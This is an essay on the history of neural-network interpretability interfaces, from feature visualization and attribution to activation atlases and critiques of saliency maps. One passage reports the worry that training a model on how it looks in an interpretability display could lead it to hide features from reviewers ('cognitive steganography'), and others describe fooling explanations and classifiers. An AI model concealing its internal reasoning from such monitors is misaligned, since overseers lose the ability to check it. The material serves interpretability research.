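Carter and Nielsen knew of a case where this had happened. White had made a "smile vector" from CelebA, a large set of labelled photographs of faces. According to his table, about 53% of the women in CelebA are smiling, compared with 40% of the men. The vector was the difference between the smiling and non-smiling averages, so it included some of the difference between women and men. Adding a smile made a face look more feminine, and removing one made it look more masculine. White duplicated photographs until the data were balanced across both attributes, and the effect disappeared.

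That correction worked because CelebA labels each face as male or not. White's vector for removing blur was harder to fix. It also made pictures brighter, apparently because the people who labelled the photographs were more likely to call dark ones blurry. CelebA has no label for brightness, so he could not balance the data. Instead, he blurred a set of photographs himself and computed a new vector from the originals and the blurred copies. In both cases someone had to notice the problem first, and Carter and Nielsen admit that nobody knows how to make sure an audit finds every such bias. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) later used corrected attribute vectors for auditing. It balances the data in a similar way, then uses the vectors to vary one attribute of a face at a time.

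The two also worried that their interfaces would produce clichés. A perfectly trained model like the one behind the shoe tool reproduces the range of its training data, so it cannot directly generate an image based on a new principle. This may not matter much for everyday craft, which they describe as largely the skilled recombination of existing practices, but it would for a new Picasso. They wondered whether a much stronger model, trained only on pre-cubist paintings, might let someone discover cubism by exploring it, but said this was beyond the models of 2017.

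Carter and Nielsen had no good way to judge interfaces meant to help people think in new ways. Image classifiers can be judged by their error rate, but no comparable benchmark existed for these tools. They asked where researchers should publish this work and what would distinguish good examples from bad. As a long-term test, they proposed looking at whether artists and scientists widely used the tools to develop new styles and new understanding. That test would take years, and even wide use would not show that people's thinking had changed.

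### Bret Victor's objections to the draft

The most searching criticism came before publication, from Bret Victor, an interface designer who led the team that founded Dynamicland, a computing research group. On 18 November 2017 he emailed Carter and Nielsen his notes on a draft. Dynamicland's archive now presents these notes as Victor (2017), *Is this the civilization we really want?*. Carter and Nielsen thank him in the published essay, but they left several of the passages he quotes almost unchanged. For example, they removed only the word "automatically" from the sentence about making the principle of enclosed space available to the user.

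Victor asked what that sentence meant, and whether the user learns the principle or just gets a bolder font. He argued that a tool augments people's intelligence only if it leaves them with a better understanding of the subject. He borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist Alan Kay, in which a bicycle amplifies the rider's own effort while a car lets the muscles wither. By this standard, the font tool is like the car. The published essay nearly concedes this point, describing the principle as "merely implicit in the model" and saying that it would be better to show it explicitly.

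But Victor objected to that plan too. He wrote that if the machine discovers the deep principles, recognizes them and finds a way to represent them, there is not much left for the person to do. By the essay's own distinction, people would then be outsourcing the search for principles as well. The objection is strong, but it may rule out too much, since people who learn algebra at school did not discover it and can still think with it. The important question is then whether users learn the principle, and neither side had tested that.

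He also complained that a model given only pixels discards the meaning fonts get from culture. At Apple, his boss once told him to stop using the typeface Optima because the company was not an Italian restaurant. He expected most font designers to reject the description of their work as competent recombination. The type foundry Rosettatype called the essay "very nice" on Twitter but saw two main obstacles, achieving the precision that fonts need and finding the right interfaces for designers. It guessed that machine learning would help with bolding and letter spacing within five to seven years.

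Later research, mostly on chatbots, gives some support to Victor's fear of dependence. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of students who debugged code with an AI assistant. Those who already understood the problem asked specific questions and did better. The others asked open-ended questions, and the assistant led them into unproductive approaches.

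### The predicted community

Carter and Nielsen predicted that within a few years a research community would form around this work, with its own workshops, conferences and standards. They expected it to publish in venues such as Distill, which stopped publishing in 2021. Interest did grow, under the name "tools for thought". Appleton dates the enthusiasm to 2019, when Nielsen and Andy Matuschak published a long essay on the subject, and notes that the phrase later came to name a category of software that venture capitalists funded. Nielsen's writing in this area turned mostly to systems for remembering what one has read.

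The predicted workshops also took place. In April 2025, 56 people met in Yokohama for a workshop on tools for thought at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. The organizers accepted 34 papers and portfolios from more than 70 submissions. But in their account of the day, Tankelevitch and colleagues still hope to "catalyze" a community, and still ask what researchers mean by "creativity" or "critical thinking" and how to measure them. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) proposes metrics for a distinction very close to the one Carter and Nielsen drew in 2017. So the part of the prediction about standards has not yet come true.

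The people building products on generative models mostly chose a different interface, the written prompt. Five years after the essay appeared, Linus Lee, an independent researcher who writes as thesephist, called it "criminally under-discussed" among them. His prototypes come close to what the essay described for text. Every's *Linus Lee Is Living With AI* (2022) describes one in which the user drags a sentence to make it longer or shorter, and another for exploring changes in how positive or polite it is. In one of the workshop papers, Zindulka and colleagues argue that such direct manipulation could free people's attention for higher-level thinking. They also suspect a drawback, because writing a prompt makes people work out what they want.

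Nielsen still makes this argument. In an interview with Sina (2025), *Michael Nielsen on being a wise optimist about science and technology*, he guessed that interfaces to existing models could keep improving for a century even if nobody ever built another model. But he thought it extremely likely that developers would build systems that act on their own, partly because that is where the money is.

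## 2018: Interfaces that combine feature images with attribution

In March 2018, three months after his essay with Nielsen, Carter was one of seven authors who applied similar ideas to an image classifier, InceptionV1. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* treats feature visualization and attribution as parts that a designer can combine, and presents a series of interfaces built from them. Mordvintsev had made the first demonstrations in 2015, Olah added attribution in early 2017, and Arvind Satyanarayan, a visiting researcher at Google, made most of the final interfaces. The running example is a photograph of a Labrador puppy and a kitten.

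### The semantic dictionary

The simplest interface, the semantic dictionary, replaces the index numbers of neurons with pictures. Next to the photograph, it shows the channels that fire most strongly at one position, each as a feature image with a bar for the size of its activation. Moving the mouse over the photograph selects another position. In the group's released code, the display opens at the position with the strongest single activation and shows the top four channels. It responds at once because the feature images for a whole layer, which take a few hours to compute, are computed in advance. Google described the gain as the difference between learning that "neuron 538 fired a little bit" and learning that the floppy ear detector fired.

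Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues argue that labeling a bar with words such as "floppy ear", instead of a picture, loses information. InceptionV1 has several channels for floppy ears, which seem to respond to slightly different lengths, degrees of droop and surroundings, and a single phrase would hide those differences. Some familiar sights have no short name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. A network may also learn something for which people have no concept. For a network that processes sound, the natural labels would probably be audio clips.

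This is a good argument against replacing pictures with words, but a weaker one against adding words to them. People usually name what they see in a feature image anyway, as the article does throughout. A written label is also a definite claim that others can check on new photographs.

In mixed4d, the semantic dictionary shows only 4 of the 528 channels, at one of 196 positions. It also ranks channels by how strongly they fire, which is a poor guide to their importance, as Zeiler and Fergus had found with their photograph of a car.

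### A picture for every position

The next interface covers the whole photograph. At each position, it treats all 528 activations as one direction and generates a feature image for it. In mixed4d this gives 196 small images, arranged in a grid that matches the photograph. The user can compare grids from different layers and see edges in the early ones give way to textures and then to ears, snouts and legs. The display scales the area of each image to the overall strength of the activations at that position, because positions with weak activations would otherwise look as vivid as the others.

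If the procedure generates each image separately, the grid is distracting, because one dog snout may face left and its neighbour right. *Activation Grids*, a notebook that accompanies the article, addresses this by sorting the positions into six overlapping groups with similar activations. Each image then combines a part of its own with a part it shares with the other images in its groups. Any image can still take any form, but similar positions more easily end up looking alike. This makes the grid easier to read, but some of the smoothness then comes from the drawing procedure rather than the network.

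The grid also merges everything the network detected at a position into one picture. A user who sees a blend of ear and fur can't tell which channels produced it.

### Activation times gradient

Neither display shows how the network uses what it detects. For this the article adds attribution, using a simple linear approximation:

attribution = a · ∂s/∂a,

where a is an activation and s is the logit of a category. Suppose a channel fires at 2.0 at some position, and the gradient of the "Labrador retriever" logit with respect to that activation is 0.5. The channel then contributes 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0 to the logit. Another that fires at 3.0 with a gradient of −0.2 contributes −0.6, so it counts as evidence against the category. The contributions add up. The attribution of a position is the sum over its channels, and the attribution of a channel is the sum over all positions. The output s can also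 be an activation in a higher layer, which makes it possible to trace influence from one hidden layer to another.

The group modified the gradient they used to calculate attribution for positions. Max pooling, a step that passes on only the largest of several neighbouring activations, normally sends the entire gradient back to that one activation. This made the maps noisy, so the group divided the gradient among the neighbouring activations in proportion to their size. They also cancelled out the checkerboard patterns caused by skipping positions.

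The rule can fail badly even on a very small network. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give an example that amounts to

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b),

where ReLU is the step that replaces negative numbers with zero. With a = b = 1, the expression in brackets is −1, ReLU turns it into 0, and f is 1. A tiny change in a or b leaves the expression negative, so both gradients are 0 and both attributions are 0. Yet if both inputs drop to 0, f drops from 1 to 0. Together they account for the whole output, and the rule gives them no credit. Removing only one of them changes nothing either, so covering one part of the input at a time, as Zeiler and Fergus did, would also miss them.

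Attribution can also overstate an input's effect. If y = ReLU(x − 10) and x = 11, the output and the gradient are both 1. The attribution to x is then 1 × 11 = 11, although removing x lowers the output by only 1.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed a remedy, Integrated Gradients, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The method starts from a baseline, such as an input of zeros, moves gradually to the actual input, and adds up the gradient along the way. In the example with two inputs, a and b rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient for each is 1 during the first half of the path and 0 afterwards, so each gets 0.5, and the two add up to the full change in f. But the result depends on the path. If a rises to 1 before b starts to rise, a gets all the credit. Integrated Gradients always uses a straight path, which is a convention rather than something the network determines.

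Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues knew that researchers had not settled on a method for attribution, and they suspected that none of the existing methods was quite right. They wrote that their choice of method did not matter for their purposes, because a designer could use almost any other method in the same interfaces.

### Following positions from layer to layer

Another weakness of saliency maps is that they explain a decision in terms of pixels, although a pixel's meaning depends on the pixels around it and changes with brightness and contrast. The article therefore applies attribution to positions in the hidden layers, so that the user can ask whether, for example, a floppy ear detected at some position mattered to the decision.

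The display shows grids of feature images for several layers, with colours laid over them. Each colour summarises how much that position contributes to each of 1,000 categories. A dimensionality reduction method compresses these 1,000 numbers so that positions supporting similar categories get similar colours. When the user hovers over a position, a legend lists the categories it supports most, and masks on the other layers highlight the positions most closely connected with it. For example, a user can point to an ear in one layer and see where in an earlier layer the evidence for it came from.

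Each position still gets a single total for everything detected there. If a channel for dog ears adds 2 to a logit and a channel for cat fur at the same position subtracts 2, the total is 0 and the position looks irrelevant. The colours also lose information, because no colour scheme can represent 1,000 separate numbers.

### Following channels

Summing attribution over positions instead of channels gives a total for each channel. The interface then shows the feature images of the channels that contributed most to the answer. Hovering over an image overlays a heatmap of that channel's activations on the photograph and lists the categories the channel supports. Clicking on the image shows the lower-layer channels that contributed most to that channel and the higher-layer channels it supports most, so the user can follow a chain of channels up or down through the network.

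The article opens with a version of this display for a single layer, mixed4d, that compares "Labrador retriever" with "tiger cat". It shows which channels favour each category and gives scores for the net evidence. The 2015 webcam tool did not provide this information, which is only as reliable as the attribution rule.

A channel's total does not show which of its activations mattered. A floppy ear channel may fire on both the puppy and a fold in a blanket, and both count towards the same total. The heatmap shows where the channel fired, but not how much each place contributed. There are also many channels that each affect the answer slightly, and the article estimates that a person would need hours to go through them all.

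Other researchers combined the same parts in different ways. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim and colleagues let the user define a concept such as "striped" with example photographs, then find the matching direction in a layer and measure how strongly a category depends on it. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda uses the same kind of linear approximation to estimate the effect of replacing activations in a language model.

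The closest descendant may be the method in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022). It draws a separate heatmap for each important channel, showing where the channel contributed to the prediction rather than just where it fired. It labels each channel with parts of real photographs where that channel mattered for the prediction. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, an ordinary saliency map highlights the head. The newer method shows separate channels for red spots and black eyes. It also shows that a channel for dotted texture, active on the bird's body, contributed more than either.

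### Grouping neurons

The displays described so far follow the network's structure, dividing the block of activations by position or by channel. The user learns either that a place in the image mattered or that a channel, such as an ear detector, mattered, but it would be more useful to know both at once. Showing every neuron separately would preserve this information, but mixed4d has 103,488 neurons.

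The article's solution is to look for groups of neurons that fire together. It writes the activations of a layer as a matrix A with one row for each position and one column for each channel, and approximates it as a product of two much smaller matrices:

A ≈ S · C, with every entry of S and C at least 0.

For mixed4d, A is 196 by 528. With six groups, S is 196 by 6 and records how strongly each group is present at each position. C is 6 by 528 and records the mixture of channels that makes up each group. Together, S and C contain 4,344 numbers. The technique is called non-negative matrix factorization. Forbidding negative numbers makes the approximation less efficient, but in the researchers' experience it produces groups that are more independent and easier to interpret. The constraint also suits the data, since ReLU never produces a negative activation.

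The user sees the photograph next to a coloured map of the groups, with one feature image for each group. Hovering over a feature image shows only the part of the photograph where that group is active. The attribution rule applies to a group as it does to a neuron. For the puppy and the kitten, the group's code gives these contributions to the two logits, with the groups ordered by where they peak in the photograph:

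| Group, left to right | "Labrador retriever" | "Tiger cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.51 |
| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 |
| 6 | −2.12 | 0.77 |

The two groups on the left provide nearly all the evidence for a Labrador. The rightmost group counts against a Labrador and in favour of a tiger cat. The six groups' contributions add up to about 4.4 for the Labrador and −0.2 for the tiger cat. The grouping is meant to reduce the explanation to an amount a person can take in, here twelve numbers.

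The approximation drops whatever six groups cannot reproduce, which might include a small detail that decided the classification. Each image also needs its own factorization, so what a user learns about "group 2" in one photograph does not apply to another.

Choosing what to approximate is also a design decision. Factorizing the activations gives groups that describe what the network detected. Factorizing the gradients would favour what could change its answer, and factorizing the attributions would favour what caused the present one. The article also describes a way to make the groups in one layer build up into those in the next, so that a diagram can show evidence flowing between them. The method splits each activation according to how much it contributes to each group in the next layer. It tends to create separate groups when the same channel has different effects in different places,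 and the authors expected later work to replace it.

### A grammar of interfaces

Having built these displays, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues describe what they have in common. They treat an interface as a set of elements. Each element has some content, such as activations or attributions, and a style of presentation, such as feature images or an ordinary chart. The content belongs to a layer, which the designer has divided into atoms: single neurons, positions, channels or groups. Operations then filter the content, or carry it over to another layer or another kind of atom. In these terms the article's own interfaces look like this:

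| Interface | Content | Presentation | Atoms | Main operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic dictionary | Activations | Feature images, bars | Neurons | Sort by strength |
| Activation grid | Activations | Feature images | Positions | Scale by strength |
| Spatial attribution | Attributions | Colours over a grid | Positions | Trace to other layers |
| Channel attribution | Attributions | Feature images, heatmap | Channels | Keep the largest, then trace |
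| Neuron groups | Activations, attributions | Feature images, coloured map | Groups | Factorize |

Such a scheme lets a designer change one entry and see whether the result makes sense. Attribution between hidden layers came about in a similar way. Researchers usually traced influence from the output back to the input because those were the layers they understood. The mathematics had always allowed the same calculation between any two layers, but the authors point out that nobody would have known what the results meant before the semantic dictionary made the contents of hidden layers readable. The article gives this as an example of interface design leading to a more general method, which it had complained at the start was missing.

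The grammar also suggested interfaces that nobody had built. Koh and Liang had recently shown how to estimate the influence of individual training examples on a model's answer. An interface that treated training examples as another kind of layer could show which of them made the floppy ear detectors fire on this puppy, or which made those detectors count as evidence for "Labrador retriever". Other interfaces might compare two models, or one model at different stages of training, but someone would first have to work out which neurons in one model correspond to which in the other.

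The grammar can describe a useless display as easily as a good one, so it does not help much with choosing among these possibilities. In the article, that choice depends on the designer's goals.

### Training a model on its reasons

The most ambitious proposal is to add the network's weights to the grammar, so that people could use the display to change the model as well as inspect it. In training from human feedback, people judge a model's outputs, which may not be enough when discrimination is spread thinly across many decisions or when a harmful decision never comes up during training. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues suggest that people could also judge how the model reached its answer, as shown in an interpretability interface. This is technically feasible because nearly all the methods behind the displays are differentiable, which lets backpropagation adjust the weights in response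 to a person's judgement of the display.

They also warn that such training, by making the model look right in the interface, "may lead to the model fooling us". This could happen without any intention on the model's part. If reviewers object whenever a certain feature appears among the top channels, training might remove the feature, or it might spread it thinly over many channels that the display leaves out. Either change would satisfy the reviewers. The article mentions that people had occasionally discussed related ideas as "cognitive steganography", after the practice of hiding one message inside another.

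### What the authors said about trust

The authors called their interfaces speculative and ended the paper with a section on whether people should trust the interfaces. They saw two assumptions that could fail. The first is that a neuron has roughly the same meaning in every image and that its feature image shows this meaning accurately. They supported this assumption with their checks in *Feature Visualization*, including dataset examples and diverse images. For polysemantic neurons, they suggested showing several images or switching to other directions. They also argued that a detector can be useful to think with even if it sometimes misfires.

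"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" also assumes that attribution makes sense at all, and it concedes more about this assumption than about the other. Recent work had suggested that many attribution methods were unreliable, and the path-dependence described above raised the question of whether the whole idea was flawed. The paper argues that the problem is smaller in the layers it focuses on. It considers attribution between adjacent layers sound because the relationship between them is essentially linear. For longer distances, it reports from experience, without giving measurements, that attribution from high-level features to the output had been much more consistent than attribution to the pixels.

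### Tests of saliency maps

Some of the work they had in mind was *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), in which Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second version for pixel values from −1 to 0, with the same weights and a correction in the first layer that exactly cancelled the shift. The two networks give the same answers and have the same gradients, so an explanation should be the same for both, but multiplying the gradient by the input gives different attributions. For example, a pixel of 0.8 with a gradient of 0.5 gets an attribution of 0.4 in the first network. In the second, the same pixel has the value −0.2 and gets −0.1.

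The researchers then exploited the weakness by calculating a constant image that, when added to the data, would make the explanation for one digit look like a hand-drawn cat. They limited the image's strength to keep the digit visible and again corrected the first layer. The network classified the digits as before, but the explanation clearly showed the cat. Integrated Gradients also showed the cat with both baselines they tried.

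*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* applies the rule that failed this test to hidden layers, where the objection is weaker. Zero is a more natural point of comparison there because an activation of zero after ReLU means that the detector did not fire, whereas the value of a black pixel is a matter of convention.

Gradients alone passed the test, but in *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017), Kindermans and colleagues showed that even in a linear model, where the gradient is simply the weights, it does not reveal the signal that the model detects.

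Seven months after the Distill article, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018). In one experiment, they replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, a later relative of InceptionV1, with random ones in 17 stages, from the output down to the input. At each stage they compared the new maps with the originals. In the other experiment, they trained new networks on images whose labels had been shuffled, which removed any real connection between image and label that a map could explain. These networks memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images.

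The plain gradient passed these tests because its maps changed substantially. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no network.

For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the signs of the attributions no longer matched the originals once the top layers were random, but a person could still make out the bird in the photograph after several more stages. This happens because multiplying by the input puts the picture back into the map, even when the gradient is meaningless. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that judging maps by eye favours methods that produce attractive pictures.

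The same reasoning applies to parts of the Distill interfaces. If someone replaced the weights above mixed4d with random ones, the semantic dictionary and the activation grid for that layer would stay the same, because they don't depend on those weights. The user would still see convincing ears and snouts while the network gave nonsense answers. Only the attributions would change, so a display of features without attribution does not explain a decision.

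### How far the reply holds

Some evidence supports the claim that attribution is steadier near the output. In InceptionV1, the steps from mixed5b to the logits are an average and a weighted sum, so the relationship is linear and activation times gradient gives exact contributions, apart from a constant. Grad-CAM, one of the methods that passed the sanity checks, also works at this level. It multiplies each channel of the last convolutional layer by its average gradient and adds the results, which is close to the article's attribution of positions.

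The argument is weaker for mixed4d, which has three more modules between it and the logits. Even neighbouring modules are not strictly adjacent layers, because some paths inside a module pass through an extra convolution with its own ReLU. A single ReLU is enough to distort the attribution. In the example with a and b, the two inputs switch off the middle unit, and the gradient then assigns them no credit for doing so. The rule can show which active detectors supported an answer, but it is much worse at showing which ones prevented another detector from firing.

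The sanity checks have also drawn criticism. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that their results depend on the task. When the images contained two objects and only one determined the label, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues proved that pure noise gets nearly the best possible score on one of the similarity measures, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. They also noted that randomizing the top layers leaves the features below intact. If those features don't respond to the grass in a photograph, a faithful map should leave the grass out both before and after randomization. In their own test, which blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation did better than the plain gradient. The sanity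 checks can therefore identify methods whose maps don't depend on the network, but they can't rank the other methods.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) later proved a limit on methods such as Integrated Gradients, whose attributions add up to the difference between the output and a baseline. For reasonably flexible models, these attributions may do no better than random guessing at showing whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output. Two models can have identical attributions and behave in opposite ways. The theorem doesn't cover activation times gradient, but only because its contributions don't generally add up to that difference. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out.

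Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every method depends on assumptions, such as the choice of baseline, and that researchers should report them with the result. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. This suggests that the choice of method matters for an interface. The layout could stay the same under a different method, but the user might well see different channels at the top and reach a different explanation. Tests that alter the input and measure the effect do not settle which explanation is right, because their results depend on the size of the altered regions and on what replaces them, as *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes.

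### No user study

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* proposes that a trustworthy interface should not lead people to false conclusions about the model. Whether an interface meets that standard depends on what its users conclude, but the article reports no user study.

Kim and colleagues, whose work the article cites, had already run such a study on saliency maps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the images, some of them wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to work out whether each network relied more on the object or on the caption. Finally, they showed the saliency maps of two networks to 50 people recruited online and asked how important the object and the caption had been to each network. According to *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, people got the right answer from the maps 52%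 of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

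## 2019: Activation atlases

The interfaces of 2018 explain one photograph at a time. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) gives an overview of what a whole layer of InceptionV1 commonly represents. An activation atlas is a zoomable map of small feature images, each of which stands for a set of similar activations from many photographs.

A gallery with one feature image per channel also covers a whole layer, and *Feature Visualization* had included one. But networks rarely use a neuron on its own, so Carter and colleagues expected a map of combinations to be more useful. They compared neurons to the letters of the alphabet, which are enough to write any English word but show far less than the words do about what English can express. Work in 2017 had left open which directions in a layer are worth picturing, and the atlas gives a practical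 answer by picturing the ones that real photographs produce.

In 2014, Andrej Karpathy had already arranged photographs on a map according to the activations they produced. Such a map shows which photographs produce similar activations, but viewers have to guess which shared features make them similar. An atlas replaces the photographs with feature images of the activations.

### Building the map

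For one layer, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run a million random photographs from the ImageNet training set through the network and pick one random position in each, avoiding the edges. In mixed4c this gives a million lists of 512 activations.
2. Place the million points on a plane with UMAP, a dimensionality reduction method. It links each point to its nearest neighbours in the original space, then looks for a flat layout that keeps linked points together.
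3. Lay a grid over the plane and average the activations in each cell.
4. Generate a feature image for each average and draw it in its cell, optionally making it larger where the cell contains more activations.
5. Estimate how much each activation contributes to every category's logit, using activation times gradient as in 2018. Average these contributions within each cell, and label the cell with the category it supports most.

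The process takes several minutes to several hours. The labels don't account for context. The same patch of water may count as evidence for one category next to a crane and for another next to a beach, and the average mixes the two. In early layers, where a texture means little without its surroundings, the average contributions are very small and the top categories are fairly arbitrary.

### An objective that rewards direction

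To generate a picture of a direction v, researchers usually maximize the dot product h · v, where h is the list of activations the picture produces at one position. This rewards strong activations as well as the right mixture, so a picture can score well by exciting the wrong neurons along with the right ones. Carter and colleagues used this objective instead:

(h · v)^(n+1) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)^n

It equals the dot product multiplied by the nth power of the cosine of the angle between h and v. Take a layer with only two neurons, with v = (1, 0) and n = 1:

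| Activations h | Dot product | Cosine | New objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The first picture activates the unwanted second neuron even more than the first neuron, yet the dot product scores it higher than the second picture, 3 to 2. The new objective scores the second picture higher, 2 to 1.8, because its direction is exactly right. A larger n penalizes a wrong direction more heavily. Rescaling the activation space so that it was stretched more evenly in all directions also helped, though the researchers did not fully understand why.

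### What the map of mixed4c contains

The atlas of mixed4c, a layer in the middle of the network, shows animal heads in the top left. Fur appears below them, followed by legs and feet on different kinds of ground, then bare ground, beaches and water. The other side has many variations of text, with people above them. Round fruit, arranged mostly by colour, lies between the people and the animals.

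The labels show how the network uses some of these things. Many of the water pictures support labels for sea animals, such as "starfish" and "stingray", although no animal is visible in them. ImageNet has very few categories for people, so pictures of people support labels for things they use or wear, such as "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie". The people in the pictures have rather uniform skin colour, and the researchers suspected that this came from the training photographs.

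Comparing layers gives a rough idea of how these concepts develop. In mixed4a there is one vague mammal-like area, in mixed4b animals and people are separate, and by mixed4e the map has distinct peninsulas. In mixed4c, sand and water appear separately and both contribute to the class "sandbar", but in mixed5b a single picture combines them.

### Fireboats and streetcars

To study one category, the user can fade out every picture that contributes little to it. For "fireboat" in mixed5b, where contributions to the logit are exact, this leaves pictures that resemble fireboats. In mixed4d, it leaves separate areas with windows, cranes and water, which the researchers summarized as "Windows + crane + water = 'fireboat'".

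The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat". When the researchers selected "streetcar", the windows stayed visible but the background changed from water to buildings. Both categories seem to use the same window detectors, and the surroundings help tell them apart. The researchers say they cherry-picked this example. The contributions in mixed4d are also only a linear estimate, so the atlas cannot show whether windows support "fireboat" only when water is nearby.

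### Snorkels, sharks and baseballs

A class activation atlas discards the activations that are irrelevant to a category and makes a new map from the rest, rather than fading pictures out in place on the full map. For these smaller sets, the researchers got better results with t-SNE, an older method similar to UMAP. One of the examples in Carter (2019), a post announcing the work on Google's research blog, is the atlas for "ibex", which contains horns and brown fur, but also rocky hillsides where one might find the animal.

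The atlas for a category depends on which activations the designer keeps. Keeping only those that support "snorkel" more than any other category gives a clear picture of ocean and colourful masks. It leaves out fish, which are evidence for a snorkel but stronger evidence for some other category. Keeping every activation that contributes enough to "snorkel" includes the fish.

The most productive display compares two categories. The horizontal position of each picture shows how much more it supports one category than the other, while t-SNE groups similar pictures vertically. For "snorkel" and "scuba diver", the snorkel end shows clear tubes, and the scuba diver end shows something round, shiny and metallic that also strongly supports "steam locomotive". Carter and colleagues suspected that the network was using its locomotive detectors to recognize air tanks. They tested this by pasting something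 that looked like the metallic picture into a photograph of a snorkeller.

"Activation Atlas" describes a stranger case from its comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark". One picture at the shark end looked partly like a baseball, and the paper concludes that the same detector responded to red stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's top answer to "great white shark", and a larger ball changed it to "baseball". Pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan was less effective at changing the answer to "wok". This was partly predictable, because the noodle pictures were closer to the middle of the display.

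The team then tried ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 ImageNet training photographs of the original category. The patches changed the answer to the intended category in about two in five photographs. This rose to about half when the researchers chose the most effective size and the best of the four corners for each photograph, which gave every patch several chances to succeed. Because a patch might also work by covering evidence for the right answer, they compared each one with a patch of random noise.

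Carter and colleagues note that they tested only one model and that many comparisons and pictures do not lead to a working patch. Adversarial patches, which an optimizer designs to fool a network, work much more reliably, and the researchers thought another approach would probably be better for a systematic search. They valued their own patches because people had devised them by understanding something about the model.

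The patches are among the best evidence in the Distill work that a display can lead someone to a true and unexpected prediction, because the test on photographs does not depend on the atlas being accurate. But the test confirms only that baseballs push the network towards "great white shark". The researchers thought the stitching was responsible, and testing a plain white ball as well would have helped to check that.

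### Limits of the method

One limit the article lists is that an atlas shows only activations that occur in the sample, so the sample must include enough photographs, and they must resemble those the user cares about. The researchers generally used a million activations but often found 100,000 sufficient.

An atlas also does not show how neurons combine to produce activations. A layer's few hundred neurons can combine in an enormous number of ways, and the atlas shows only the common results, so it gives users little help in thinking about new combinations. The maps are also not aligned, so a feature in one layer may appear in a completely different place in the next layer's map. Atlases of two slightly different models are hard to compare for the same reason, and the researchers thought this made atlases inadequate for improving a model.

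UMAP and t-SNE can give different maps, and either can change a lot with its parameters. The size of the grid is also somewhat arbitrary, and cells that are too large can hide features. If half the activations in a cell are (2, 0) and the other half are (0, 2), the average is (1, 1), and the picture shows a mixture that occurs in none of the photographs. Some displays link the grid to the zoom level, so the cells become finer as the user zooms in.

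They also tried clustering the activations in the original space, which would avoid averaging points that are close only on the flat map. They kept the grid because the clusters' pictures looked worse to them and because a grid allows zooming. The first reason is weak because better-looking pictures are not necessarily more accurate.

### What closeness on the map means

An atlas depends on its layout more than an ordinary scatterplot does. If UMAP misplaces a point on a scatterplot, one dot is wrong, but in an atlas the point also enters the wrong average and changes the resulting picture. *Low-dimensional embeddings* (2025) notes that low-dimensional maps like UMAP's are now common in fields from genetics to sports analytics. Biologists in particular have argued about how far to trust them.

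Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original gene data with its 30 nearest neighbours on the flat map. The average Jaccard distance between the two sets, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common, was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, two sets of 30 share about 14 members. They also trained a neural network to force the data into the shape of an elephant, and it matched or beat UMAP and t-SNE on two measures of how well the map preserved distances and variation.

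Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but argued that it relied on the wrong measure. On their UMAP and t-SNE maps, fewer than 40% of a cell's 10 nearest neighbours were its nearest neighbours in the original data. However, the neighbours belonged to the same class as the cell more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 62% for the elephant and a simpler linear map. The class labels came from clustering, which might have favoured UMAP and t-SNE, so they also simulated data with known classes and reached the same conclusion.

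The two findings are compatible. If they carry over from genes to InceptionV1, which neither study tested, adjacent pictures in an atlas usually show similar things, and averaging the activations within a cell is reasonable even though many of the most similar activations are elsewhere. But pictures that are far apart are not necessarily dissimilar, since the picture most similar to a given ear may well be on another part of the map.

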